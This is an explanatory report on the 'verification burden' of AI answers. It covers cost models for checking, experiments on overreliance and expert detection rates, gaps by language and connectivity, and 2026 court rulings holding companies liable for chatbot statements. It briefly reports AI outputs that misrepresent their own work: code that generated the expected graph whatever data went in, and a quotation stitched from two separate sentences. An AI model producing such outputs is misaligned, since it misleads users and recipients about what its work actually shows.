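# Who checks AI answers for errors, and how the design of a product shifts that work

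## What it takes to check an AI answer, and what it costs

AI assistants answer questions fluently on almost any subject, but some of their answers are wrong. Wrong answers look much like right ones, so finding them takes work. That work may fall to the company that built the model, the organisation that put it into a product, the person who asked, or whoever ends up with the result. The *verification burden* is the time, skill and money it takes to find out whether an AI answer is right, and the term also covers who supplies them. An *uncaught error* is a wrong answer that someone accepts and uses because nobody noticed it was wrong. People who design these tools shift the verification burden, often without meaning to, whenever they add a warning or leave out a link.

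### From suspicion to correction

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief that quotes figures from three companies' financial filings. Writing the brief by hand takes ninety minutes. The draft has two wrong figures. One analyst checks it against the filings, fixes both figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Checking and fixing the draft therefore takes an extra twenty-eight minutes, and the faster analyst has only postponed that work, because the brief goes to someone else with both errors still in it.

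The careful analyst first had to suspect an error, which was hard to spot from the draft alone because a wrong revenue figure appears in the right place with a plausible number of digits. The analyst then had to find the right filing and the right table in it, and check whether the figure there was for the same financial year and whether it covered the whole group or one division. Finally, the analyst had to correct the draft, which might also mean changing a growth rate or a sentence about the trend that relied on the wrong figure.

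An error in an AI answer survives if any step in catching it fails. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on people who use AI advice to get something done, and distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the mistake. Nearly all the studies in the review measure whether people relied on the answer, but researchers more often infer the earlier doubting and checking than observe them, so it is often unclear which step failed. In one real case, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

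Suspicion also affects how people check an answer. Gu and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts verify data analyses made by an AI. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), these analysts first reviewed what the tool had done, and didn't ask whether the result made sense until something looked wrong. A wrong result could pass this first review if the procedure looked sound.

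The evidence needed to check an answer can be hard to get. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists paywalled journals, patchy connections, the price of mobile data and a shortage of local reference works as obstacles. In professional work, the main burden is the time an expert spends reading. OpenAI announced that frontier models could do the tasks in GDPval, its test built from real occupational work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. When an expert reviews each output and redoes the ones that fail, the speedup for GPT-5, a 2025 model, is between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Lijo calculates that review time alone would cap the speedup at 3.6 times, because an expert would still have to read even a flawless draft.

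### False claims, unsupported claims and omissions

The evidence the analyst needs depends on the error. If the brief states a false revenue figure, the analyst can catch it with any reliable source that gives the correct one.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is narrower than checking whether the claim is true, and it requires reading the cited passage. Suppose the brief cites page 40 of a filing for a figure that does not appear there. The figure may still be true, so an analyst who confirms it elsewhere without opening page 40 will miss the bad citation. A claim can also match its source exactly and still be false, because the source is out of date.

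Checking an answer claim by claim does not reveal what it leaves out. If the brief fails to mention that one of the companies has restated its earnings, every sentence in it can still be correct. To find the omission, the checker has to start from the filings, or from a sound idea of what such a brief should contain, and compare the answer against that. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which examines AI-written clinical notes, finds that AI models acting as judges are poor at this. Human reviewers seem to be no worse at catching omissions than other errors, though they often miss both. When Biro and colleagues planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients, the reviewing physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the plain errors.

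### The people who can check

Four parties could have caught the wrong figure. The *provider*, the company that builds the model, can test it before release but does not know what the brief is for. The *deployer*, the organisation that puts the model into a product or workflow, decides how answers appear on the screen, including whether each figure links to its source line in the filing. The *user* is the analyst who asked. The *recipient* receives work made with the AI but did not use it. Here that is perhaps a board member, and in other cases a judge or a patient. The recipient often has the most to lose and the least information for checking the work, because a finished brief need not show which numbers came from a model.

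These parties differ in skill as well as position. *The Verification Shift* (Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, 2026) points out that a superficial check is of little use, because the checker must understand the work well enough to challenge it. Employees who can do that are among the scarcest in a firm, and a reviewer who bears no consequences for errors will check less carefully.

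Researchers call accepting a wrong AI answer *overreliance* and rejecting a right one *underreliance*. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that few researchers study underreliance, although it can do as much harm. Someone who distrusts everything an AI produces will never overrely on it, but will get no use out of it. The aim is therefore *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is better than one's own and rejecting it when it is worse. For example, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked people to estimate the number of chickpeas in a jar that held 403, and then showed them an estimate from GPT-4o. Someone who guessed 150 would do better to switch to an AI estimate of 250, which is still wrong but closer.

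### A cost model

People seem to judge roughly whether an AI answer is worth checking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of going along with the AI. Earlier researchers had tended to blame overreliance on fixed cognitive biases.

Five quantities are enough for a simple version. Let *p* be the error rate, the share of answers that are wrong, and *v* the chance that the user checks an answer. The detection rate *d* is the share of wrong answers that a check finds, among the wrong answers checked. A check costs *c*, and an uncaught error causes a loss *L*, both in minutes. A wrong answer gets through unless the user checks it and also finds the mistake, so

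share of answers that are uncaught errors = *p*(1 − *vd*)

The user pays *c* for every answer checked, right or wrong, but a check earns something back only when the answer was wrong and the check finds the mistake. Checking therefore pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

An error still has to be fixed after it is caught, so *L* should include only the loss beyond the cost of the repair. The formula also leaves out *false alarms*, the correct answers that a checker rejects.

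The numbers in the table are invented. They suppose that 5% of answers are wrong and that an uncaught error costs 200 minutes.

| User | Cost of a check | Detection rate | Average gain from a check, before its cost | Does the user check? | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 min | 0.9 | 9 min | Yes | 0.5% |
| Novice | 15 min | 0.5 | 5 min | No | 5% |
| Novice with a cheaper check | 3 min | 0.5 | 5 min | Yes | 2.5% |
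| The same novice, with half the loss falling on someone else | 3 min | 0.5 | 2.5 min | No | 5% |

It is sensible for the novice to skip the check, since it would take fifteen minutes and save only five. A design that takes the user straight to the relevant passage might cut the checking time to three minutes, which would make the check worthwhile. The novice would be no better at judging the passage, though, and would still miss half the errors. In the bottom row, the tool and the total damage are the same as before, but the damage is distributed differently, which is enough to cancel the design's entire benefit.

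Experiments support the direction of these effects. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance, and so did higher pay for correct answers. Explanations helped on hard mazes, where following them took much less effort than solving the maze, but made no difference on easy ones. A paragraph of legal advice is harder to check than a maze solution because it has no equivalent of a single visible exit.

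The expert's detection rate of 0.9 may be the most optimistic number in the table. At 0.3, which is about the rate the physicians achieved with planted errors, checking would still save time, but only one minute, and 3.5% of answers would be uncaught errors. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) infer an even lower rate for one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician fully matched the experts' labels on 44.7% of cases, compared with 36.8% for the AI alone. With the AI's output, the clinician took about a third less time and scored 39.5%, which in their model means detecting roughly 9% of the AI's errors. A single clinician's results do little more than illustrate the method, but having a human in the workflow clearly doesn't guarantee a high *d*.

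### Why better models get less checking

The benefit of checking rises with the error rate *p*, so a better model weakens the reason to check. The expert in the table breaks even at an error rate of about 1.1%. If the model's error rate drops from 5% to 1%, a check takes 2 minutes but saves only 1.8 on average, so the expert stops checking. Uncaught errors then rise from 0.5% of answers to 1%, even though the model makes a fifth as many mistakes.

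The expert is still better off with the new AI model, losing an average of 2 minutes per answer, all of it expected loss from errors, instead of the 3 minutes lost with the old one, which were 2 for the check and 1 in expected loss. But if half the loss from errors falls on someone else, the expert stops checking while the error rate is still 2%, and the total loss to everyone rises to 4 minutes per answer, more than with the old model. Huang and colleagues prove a more general result. In their theoretical model, a very small difference in checking ability can flip a rational worker from one way of working to another, and a more capable AI can lead rational workers who are weak checkers to hand over work their employer would prefer they did themselves.

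Real users can also check less without stopping altogether, an option the formula's all-or-nothing choice leaves out. Lijo treats checking as a search in which each further minute finds less. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to fix if it gets through. A worker who knows the true error rate will then let about 0.85% of drafts through with a mistake, whether the model errs on 2% of them or 20%. A better model saves this worker time but doesn't reduce the share of mistakes that get through until its error rate drops below 0.85%, when the worker stops checking.

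Employers who pay people to check AI answers face the same problem, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a firm may find it rational to accept occasional failures, or even to prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff attentive. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) start from what is in effect the same formula for uncaught errors. They show that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate, so a tenfold drop in errors raises the minimum pay tenfold. More sophisticated pay schedules can slow this growth but cannot stop it as long as pay depends on accuracy alone. They propose planting *seeded errors*, which are deliberate wrong answers,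 and paying a bonus for catching them, because the reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants.

Even people who keep looking miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a face-matching experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, described in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, participants missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly half of them when only one pair in ten was. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that students missed 51.1% of cancerous blood cells when these made up 10% of the images. A majority vote of seven students missed more than one student did, because the average student missed more than half of the cancerous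 cells. Both experiments used pictures rather than AI answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over. If the effect does, *d* falls along with *p*, and the formula with a fixed *d* is too optimistic about reliable models.

There is less evidence from AI assistance itself. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people judged whether statements were true or false after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the odds. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was certain than when it was even odds, though the reduced effort made their own judgement only slightly worse. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, people who assessed job candidates did better with a less accurate AI, apparently because they stayed alert. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the wording of the AI's description changed along with its accuracy, so either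 could have caused the difference.

When AI makes answers easier to produce, the number of answers grows, so total errors can rise even as the error rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development. If better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

### Users who do not know the odds

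Users don't know the values of *p*, *d* and *L* that the formula requires. Estimating *p* properly is slow. Lijo calculates that someone would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no mistakes to be 95% confident that a model errs on fewer than 0.85% of them. Ordinary use is a poor way to learn *p*. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned quickly, and came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, rates that Jones and colleagues treat as equivalent.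 Most users of a deployed tool don't get that feedback either.

People misjudge *d* as well. Of the statements that participants in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues called definitely false, 29% were true. This overconfidence led them to rely too little on the AI. When GPT-4o was confident, they would have scored higher by following it. They had also put in less effort, so a user who checks less may not be trusting the AI more. The loss, *L*, often comes weeks later and falls on someone else.

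People use cues instead of these numbers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that readers judge AI answers largely by how fluent they are and how they cite sources, both of which can hide factual mistakes. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, describes an office worker who asks an AI whether a contract clause is enforceable. The worker lacks the background to judge the law, so can judge only the explanation. Whether work is labeled as an AI's also matters. In an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, reported in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, participants were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it.

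Cues would do no harm if they led people to check the incorrect answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found no significant difference in how much people checked right and wrong answers when they saw plain AI text with no indication of uncertainty. Some displays of uncertainty did change that. But with plain text, people choose which answers to check more or less at random, so at an error rate of 5%, about 19 in 20 checks are of correct answers. The formula is therefore a fair guide to the direction of a design change's effect on people, but a poor guide to its size.

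Mistaken beliefs about *p* also do more harm when they make the AI seem more reliable than it is. In the mathematical model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), people who underestimate an AI still gain from a better one, but more slowly, while for people who overestimate it, a better AI can lower the joint result. Lijo calculates the difference in minutes, again for errors that take five minutes to find on average. A worker who believes the model errs ten times less often than it does appears to save about 12 minutes a task but loses 33.5 once the extra errors are counted. A worker who makes the opposite mistake loses 7. He tested the prediction on AI reviewers rather than people. A reviewer given the drafter's true error rate let no wrong figure through. When its instructions gave a rate ten times too low, the same reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine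 figures in each brief and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs.

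## How the burden varies with knowledge, language and time

How often the model is wrong, how much effort a check takes and how many errors the user catches all depend on who is using the tool. Knowing the subject mainly helps a user suspect and recognise mistakes. Language can affect all three, including how often the model is wrong and whether a source exists that the user can read. Time pressure makes each minute of checking harder to spare and tends to cut checks short. A deployer trying to identify the users least able to check has to consider knowledge, language and time separately, because a remedy for one often does nothing for the others. The evidence is fairly good on knowledge, patchy on language and almost all indirect on time.

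### Knowledge of the subject

Otis and colleagues ran a field experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received an AI business mentor. Low performers did worse with the mentor and high performers did better, so the average effect was nil. As Dang and Nguyen (2026) recount in *Verified, not generated*, the entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose to act on.

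The stronger entrepreneurs seem to have done better because they spotted more of the bad suggestions, which presumably made up a similar share of the advice each group received. But business advice is rarely right or wrong in the way a revenue figure is, and a struggling firm may also lack the cash or customers to profit from good advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that weaker users can lose from unscreened advice than of why they do.

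In other settings weaker users gain the most. Dang and Nguyen cite customer support, where an assistant trained on successful agents' conversations helped novices most, and online sales, where inexperienced agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. They argue that whether weaker users gain more than stronger ones depends on who screens the output. Weaker users receive expertise they lacked if the output is reliably good or someone has already checked it, as a tutor did in the university course Dang and Nguyen studied. But sorting good output from bad themselves takes knowledge they are short of. The argument fits the results, though it rests on comparing studies that also differ in country, task and model.

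Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, describe how people's knowledge affects what they check. They watched 16 academic researchers think aloud for half an hour while using an AI tool, most often ChatGPT with GPT-4o, on tasks the participants had already planned. The participants did not know that the study was about checking. All of them judged answers against what they already knew, and they often checked an answer that conflicted with it. One noticed that the tool had written "GPT-4" where the paper said "GPT-4V", but let it pass because the difference didn't matter for the task. The same participant did check where a dataset came from, because the purpose of the task was to understand the dataset.

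Someone new to a topic has no prior knowledge to compare an answer with. Participants who asked for summaries of papers they knew checked selected points, but they often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking them. One participant, a beginner in evaluation methods, met a term they had never heard of and took its novelty as a sign that the answer was useful. So knowledge affects whether people check an answer, as well as whether the check succeeds. But at another point in the session, the same beginner responded to unfamiliar material by turning to the sources, and other participants also said that being new to a topic made them more careful. The method probably undercounts skipped checks, since people don't voice a quick decision not to check.

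Knowledge can also lower the error rate, because people who understand a task can describe it better. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students about using AI tools they didn't fully trust. One student spent two hours prompting an AI for help with a data operation in R, a programming language for statistics, but failed because they didn't understand the operation well enough to ask for it. The student then learned it from documentation and videos in thirty minutes. Shortly afterwards, the student found that a graph stayed the same whatever data went in, because the AI's code contained a function that generated the expected result.

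That student had also left the job of setting up a data frame to the AI for so long that they had forgotten how to do it, though it is one of the first things an R user learns. Twenty of the 36 interviewees named this kind of skill loss as a risk. If it is common, a user who can check answers when a tool is introduced may be less able to check them a year later. The interviews make that plausible, but nobody tested the students' skills before and after they used AI.

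How often people say they check AI answers doesn't show who is exposed to errors. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in German-speaking countries, in December 2024 and January 2025. Among those who used AI chatbots, 38% said they always verify the answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Some of the "always" group also said they accept AI summaries without checking. One respondent had a rule close to the cost model, which was to check more when a mistake would matter more, when they couldn't settle the question from their own knowledge, and when the answer seemed illogical. Others checked only if an answer looked strange, which does little to protect people who don't know the subject well enough to notice.

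Ryser and colleagues also cite two larger surveys that found much less checking. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. In the other, by the consultancy EY, fewer than a third of users regularly verified what AI gave them. Wording and sampling probably explain much of the difference between surveys. None of these figures can be used as the value of *v*, the chance that a user checks a given answer.

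### How many errors experts catch

Several recent studies of medical professionals suggest that experts cannot always protect themselves from AI errors, even if knowledge helps people find them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those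 offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Those averages cover all six cases, although only three had planted errors. If both groups performed the same on the other three, the gap in correct diagnoses on the flawed cases was about 29 percentage points. That gap isn't a detection rate, because a physician who caught every planted error would still have had to reach the diagnosis without the AI's help, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice.

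In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with AI help. The physicians also judged whether the sources cited with each AI answer supported it. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they found no support in the sources, but only 35% of the time when at least one source seemed to support it. They also adopted correct advice more often when they found a supporting source, 77% of the time instead of 34%. The citations may not fully explain the drop in resistance, since a physician already leaning towards the AI's answer may read its sources more generously. Still, the physicians accepted most of the wrong advice that seemed to have support, even though they had looked at the evidence.

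*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) gives the most direct count of the errors experts miss. Medical experts, students training for medical professions and AI researchers reviewed chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, one section at a time. The answers came from two smaller models and from GPT-4.1, which was prompted to insert factual errors. GPT-5 then searched the same answers for errors. Working separately, a second group of medical experts and a group of fact-checkers judged mainly the sections where the first reviewers disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

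Measured against the second experts' rulings, a first reviewer found 21% of the sections with errors. That is a little worse than physicians did with the planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients. The breakdown by group is more surprising:

| First reviewers | Share of erroneous sections found | Share of their error reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 90% |
| Students | 22% | 89% |
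| Medical experts | 12% | 80% |

The groups reviewed different sections, so the ranking may partly reflect which sections each group saw. But the students and AI researchers also had to find at least one source for each answer, whereas the medical experts could rely on memory. If that explains the difference, expertise made checking easier but also made the checks worse. In 12% of their initial judgements, though, the second set of medical experts said they couldn't rule on a section without looking something up.

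Some of the missed errors could be caught without medical knowledge. The reviewers' guidelines include a chatbot answer on killing parasites in pork by freezing, which wrongly said that the meat must stay in the freezer longer at lower temperatures. A reader could catch this by comparing the numbers. Reading for a general impression is a poor way to find errors. Among short answers with an error in every section, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate".

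The 21% is probably too harsh on the first reviewers. Their instructions said that they need not verify references and that many if not most sections would be correct, while the second experts could count a false citation or an omission as an error. The second experts also read earlier reviewers' comments, including GPT-5's, before their final ruling, and when two of them ruled on the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time. Some of the misses were more than quibbles, however. In 35% of their initial judgements, made before they read any comments, the second experts saw an error that would hinder the patient's understanding or actions. Cecil and Freedman then applied the same method to part of an existing medical dataset. Medical experts judged that 78% of the sections that GPT-5 flagged but the original annotators had left unmarked contained an error. One such error was a claim about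 how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a prenatal test.

Until a deployer has run its own test, it would do better to assume that its experts catch only 20% or 30% of errors. Experts are still the better choice for questions that depend on judgement, but leaving them out of the map isn't safe.

### Language and connections

A model can be wrong more often in one language than in another, which leaves some users with more errors to find. *Alignment Debt* summarises research in which multilingual models performed considerably worse on non-English inputs, and further training on culturally relevant data recovered only a few percentage points. Most of Africa's more than two thousand languages have very little data for training or testing models. Speech recognition systems also still make mistakes with African-accented English, so a model may give a good answer to a question the user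 didn't ask. This research covers models up to 2025 and mostly measures general performance. It supports the direction of the effect but does not give a value for *p* in any particular language.

An overall error rate can hide a gap between languages. Suppose 90% of a tool's questions are in English, with an error rate of 3%, and 10% are in Burmese, with an error rate of 15%. The overall rate is 4.2%, which looks acceptable, but Burmese speakers get more than a third of the wrong answers.

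These users may also find checking harder. A student interviewed by Viana and colleagues, a native Burmese speaker, said that ChatGPT's Burmese wasn't good enough to read or translate the Burmese scholarship that the student's dissertation depended on. A tool with this limitation can't direct a user to the right passage. Reference works also cover some regions better than others. According to *Alignment Debt*, North America and Western Europe account for a large share of Wikipedia's articles about places, while much of Africa has few. A user checking a claim about a local clinic or a district's history may therefore have to search for longer. If nobody has published anything on the subject, even a long search will almost never reveal an error.

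*Alignment Debt* surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, of whom 385 reported problems that fitted one or more of four types.

| Type of burden | What users reported | Share affected | Check answers, if affected | Check answers, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | Misunderstood accent or language, lack of cultural awareness, bias, rude tone | 51.9% | 86.0% | 82.7% |
| Infrastructural | Weak signal, slow loading | 43.1% | 80.7% | 87.2% |
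| Epistemic | Wrong answers, misinformation, no sources or reasoning shown | 33.8% | 91.5% | 80.8% |
| Interaction | Difficulty with prompting or being understood | 14.0% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

Two rows fit the cost model. People who had met unreliable or unsourced answers, and so had reason to think *p* was high, were more likely to check, and this difference was statistically significant. People with poor connections, for whom *c* was high, were less likely to check, but that difference was not significant and may be due to chance. A real effect would make sense, because a slow connection delays the web page needed to check an answer as well as the answer itself. Connections also differed by country, with 47.0% of the Kenyan respondents having infrastructural problems, compared with 33.9% of the Nigerians.

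The link between unreliable answers and checking could run the other way, since people who check more will find more mistakes. In the epistemic group, more people complained that the AI didn't show its sources or reasoning than that its answers were wrong. Those users may have gone elsewhere simply because they had no link to follow.

Users with more types of burden said they checked answers against more kinds of source, such as Google, academic databases or Wikipedia. But the correlation was only 0.147, so the number of burdens accounts for about 2% of the variation in how users rank on sources. The median was one kind of source for people with one, two or three types of burden. The average was 3.5 for those with all four, but that group had only six people. A deployer could not use a count of burdens to predict how thoroughly someone checks.

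These findings are self-reported, and people tend to overstate careful habits. The survey counted anyone who named an outside source as a checker, however rarely they used it, and nobody tested whether the checks caught anything. About 95% of respondents were under 35, and about 85% had tertiary education. The researchers recruited them largely through social media, with a questionnaire in English and French. People who are often offline or read only Swahili or Yoruba were the least likely to take part, so the real burden across the two countries is probably heavier.

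Viana and colleagues interviewed 15 non-native and 21 native speakers of English. All were graduate students at one American university, so the comparison concerns proficiency in English, not asking an AI questions in different languages. Twelve of the 15 non-native speakers said they checked answers outside AI tools, as did 19 of the 21 native speakers. Seven of the 15 compared answers from different AI models, against 5 of the 21. The groups are too small for either difference to mean much. The second is still worth testing properly, because asking another model is an attractive shortcut for someone who reads English sources slowly. It takes less effort, but may catch a smaller share of errors if both models have the same gaps in their training.

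The two groups differed more in whether they had stopped using AI for particular tasks after it failed them. Sixteen of the 21 native speakers had, compared with 6 of the 15 non-native speakers. Perhaps the non-native speakers had poorer alternatives. One said there was no writing tutor available, "so I have no checkpoint". Another used AI to make sure that emails didn't sound rude. Someone who needs an AI's help to judge tone in English will find it hard to notice when the AI gets the tone wrong, and may only find out from the recipient. This is a reasonable inference from the interviews, but they didn't include a test of how many errors either group caught.

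### Time pressure

There is little direct evidence for the common expectation that hurried people check less and miss more when they do check, because the researchers in these studies mostly cited time pressure as an explanation instead of varying it. One student interviewed by Viana and colleagues normally kept AI out of brainstorming but used it once when stressed and out of time. Ryser and colleagues suggest time pressure as one reason why people who claim to verify everything still accept some summaries unchecked. In the trial with planted diagnostic errors, both groups had the same 75 minutes, or 12.5 minutes per case, so the trial did not measure the effect of a tighter limit.

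The evidence is better on how busy people ration their checking. Six of the 16 researchers watched by Visani Scozzi and colleagues put off checking until they needed the information for something they were writing. This can be sensible, because many answers never end up in a paper and checking those would waste time. But by then the researcher may have built further work on a false claim. Earlier psychological research found that information people accept as true when they first see it continues to influence their reasoning. Visani Scozzi and colleagues add that new researchers may never reach the point of checking.

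Another participant saved effort by checking only a sample of quotes. After past trouble with inaccurate quotations, this researcher looked up one quote an AI had taken from a paper and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The researcher then accepted the next two quotes without checking them. One good quote is weak evidence about the next, particularly when the AI has joined parts of two sentences to make it.

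Checking even one claim can be slow. A participant who searched a paper for "mind perception theory" found nothing, then tried again without the word "theory" and found the passage. Others failed to locate a claim because the AI had reworded it. When checks take this long, some people stop using the tool. One graduate student stopped asking AI for research papers because sorting real papers from fake ones took at least as long as an ordinary search. People who stop using the tool avoid the errors they would have missed, but they also lose whatever help it could have given.

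More time would not fix everything, because a reader who doesn't suspect an error has no reason to spend the time checking. The students and medical experts who worked part-time as first reviewers for Cecil and Freedman were paid by the hour and set their own schedules, and they still missed most of the errors.

### Finding the users who can least afford to check

Knowledge, language and time also interact. Lijo's treatment of checking as a search can be extended to show how. Let *t* be the minutes available for a check and *s* the minutes lost before reading can begin, while the user hunts for a source or waits for it to load. Let *m* be the average number of minutes of reading it takes to find an error that the user is able to recognise, and *r* the share of errors that the user could recognise given unlimited time. For checks longer than *s*, the detection rate is then

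*d* = *r*(1 − e^(−(*t* − *s*)/*m*))

Subject knowledge mostly changes *r*. Reading in a second language raises *m*, a poor connection raises *s*, and a deadline limits *t*. The numbers below are invented for a case in which everyone checks every answer.

| User | *p* | *r* | *m* | *s* | Uncaught errors, 10-minute check | Uncaught errors, 3-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 5% | 0.6 | 5 min | 0 min | 2.4% | 3.6% |
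| Newcomer to the subject | 5% | 0.3 | 5 min | 0 min | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Specialist with a slow connection | 5% | 0.6 | 5 min | 2 min | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| Specialist working in a poorly served language | 10% | 0.6 | 10 min | 0 min | 6.2% | 8.4% |

A slow connection hardly matters to a specialist who has ten minutes to check an answer, but with only three minutes, a specialist on a slow connection lets more errors through than a newcomer on a fast one. A deployer who sorted users by expertise alone would miss this, and might spend money on training when a lighter web page would help more.

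Extra time does little for the newcomer, who would still miss errors in 3.5% of answers after an unlimited search because a newcomer can't recognise them. The specialist in the poorly served language is worse off with ten minutes than anyone else is with three. To close that gap, the model has to make fewer mistakes in that language or someone else has to catch them, because faster pages and longer deadlines won't be enough.

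A deployer can measure some of these quantities directly from server logs, which show how long sources take to open and often how long people wait before they use an answer. *Alignment Debt* recommends tracking how often users verify, how long it takes them and how much data each task uses. The deployer needs a test with seeded errors to estimate *r* and *m*, and an audit of real answers in each language to estimate *p*.

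The audit has to sample each group separately. If a deployer draws 350 answers at random from the tool in the earlier example, only about 35 will be in Burmese. Five errors among them would be consistent with a true error rate of about 6% to 29%, too wide a range to tell whether Burmese speakers need a different design.

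## Who is held responsible for checking, and who ends up doing it

Providers formally assign the checking to users, regardless of their knowledge or time. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) quotes Google's notice on its AI search summaries: "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses". Deployers use similar wording. ACC Docket's article *AI Counsel* urges lawyers to verify everything an AI tells them, and the AI summariser that comes with the article carries a notice to double-check the results.

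A notice like this doesn't make checking easier, because it doesn't identify the doubtful claim or the source that would settle it. It may still make people check more, which experiments can test. Courts decide whether it protects the company when an answer is wrong, and they issued several relevant rulings in 2026.

### When companies answer for their chatbots

In an early case, Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to give. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. He also rejected the argument that the customer could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, because the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one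 part of its website against another. PYMNTS treats the ruling as establishing that companies are liable for their AI systems' statements, but a decision by a small-claims tribunal in one Canadian province doesn't bind other courts.

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result, according to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026). A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. The court treated the false statements as the clinic's own and held that the clinic would be responsible even if it had trained the chatbot only on accurate data. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, for chatbots on companies' own websites. It warns companies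 that deploy chatbots that they may not be able to shift the blame to the vendor. The Hamm court allowed its ruling to be appealed, and DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision as of June 2026. California has passed a law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

The Munich case concerned false statements about two related publishing companies. When someone searched for one of them with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the AI overview answered yes and described subscription traps. It had confused the publishers with other firms. On 28 May 2026 the regional court LG München I (2026) issued a preliminary injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

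Google's lawyers argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that someone who makes a false statement is usually still liable even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because some people read only the front page. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Google itself could have compared the overview with the pages it was based on, but didn't do so even after the publishers complained. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms.

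Boyd describes the case as one about Google's on-screen warning, but the judges don't discuss that warning in their judgment. They found that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so they didn't have to decide what a clear warning beside the text would have changed. Their reasoning suggests that such a warning wouldn't have changed much. Google was preparing an appeal in June, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

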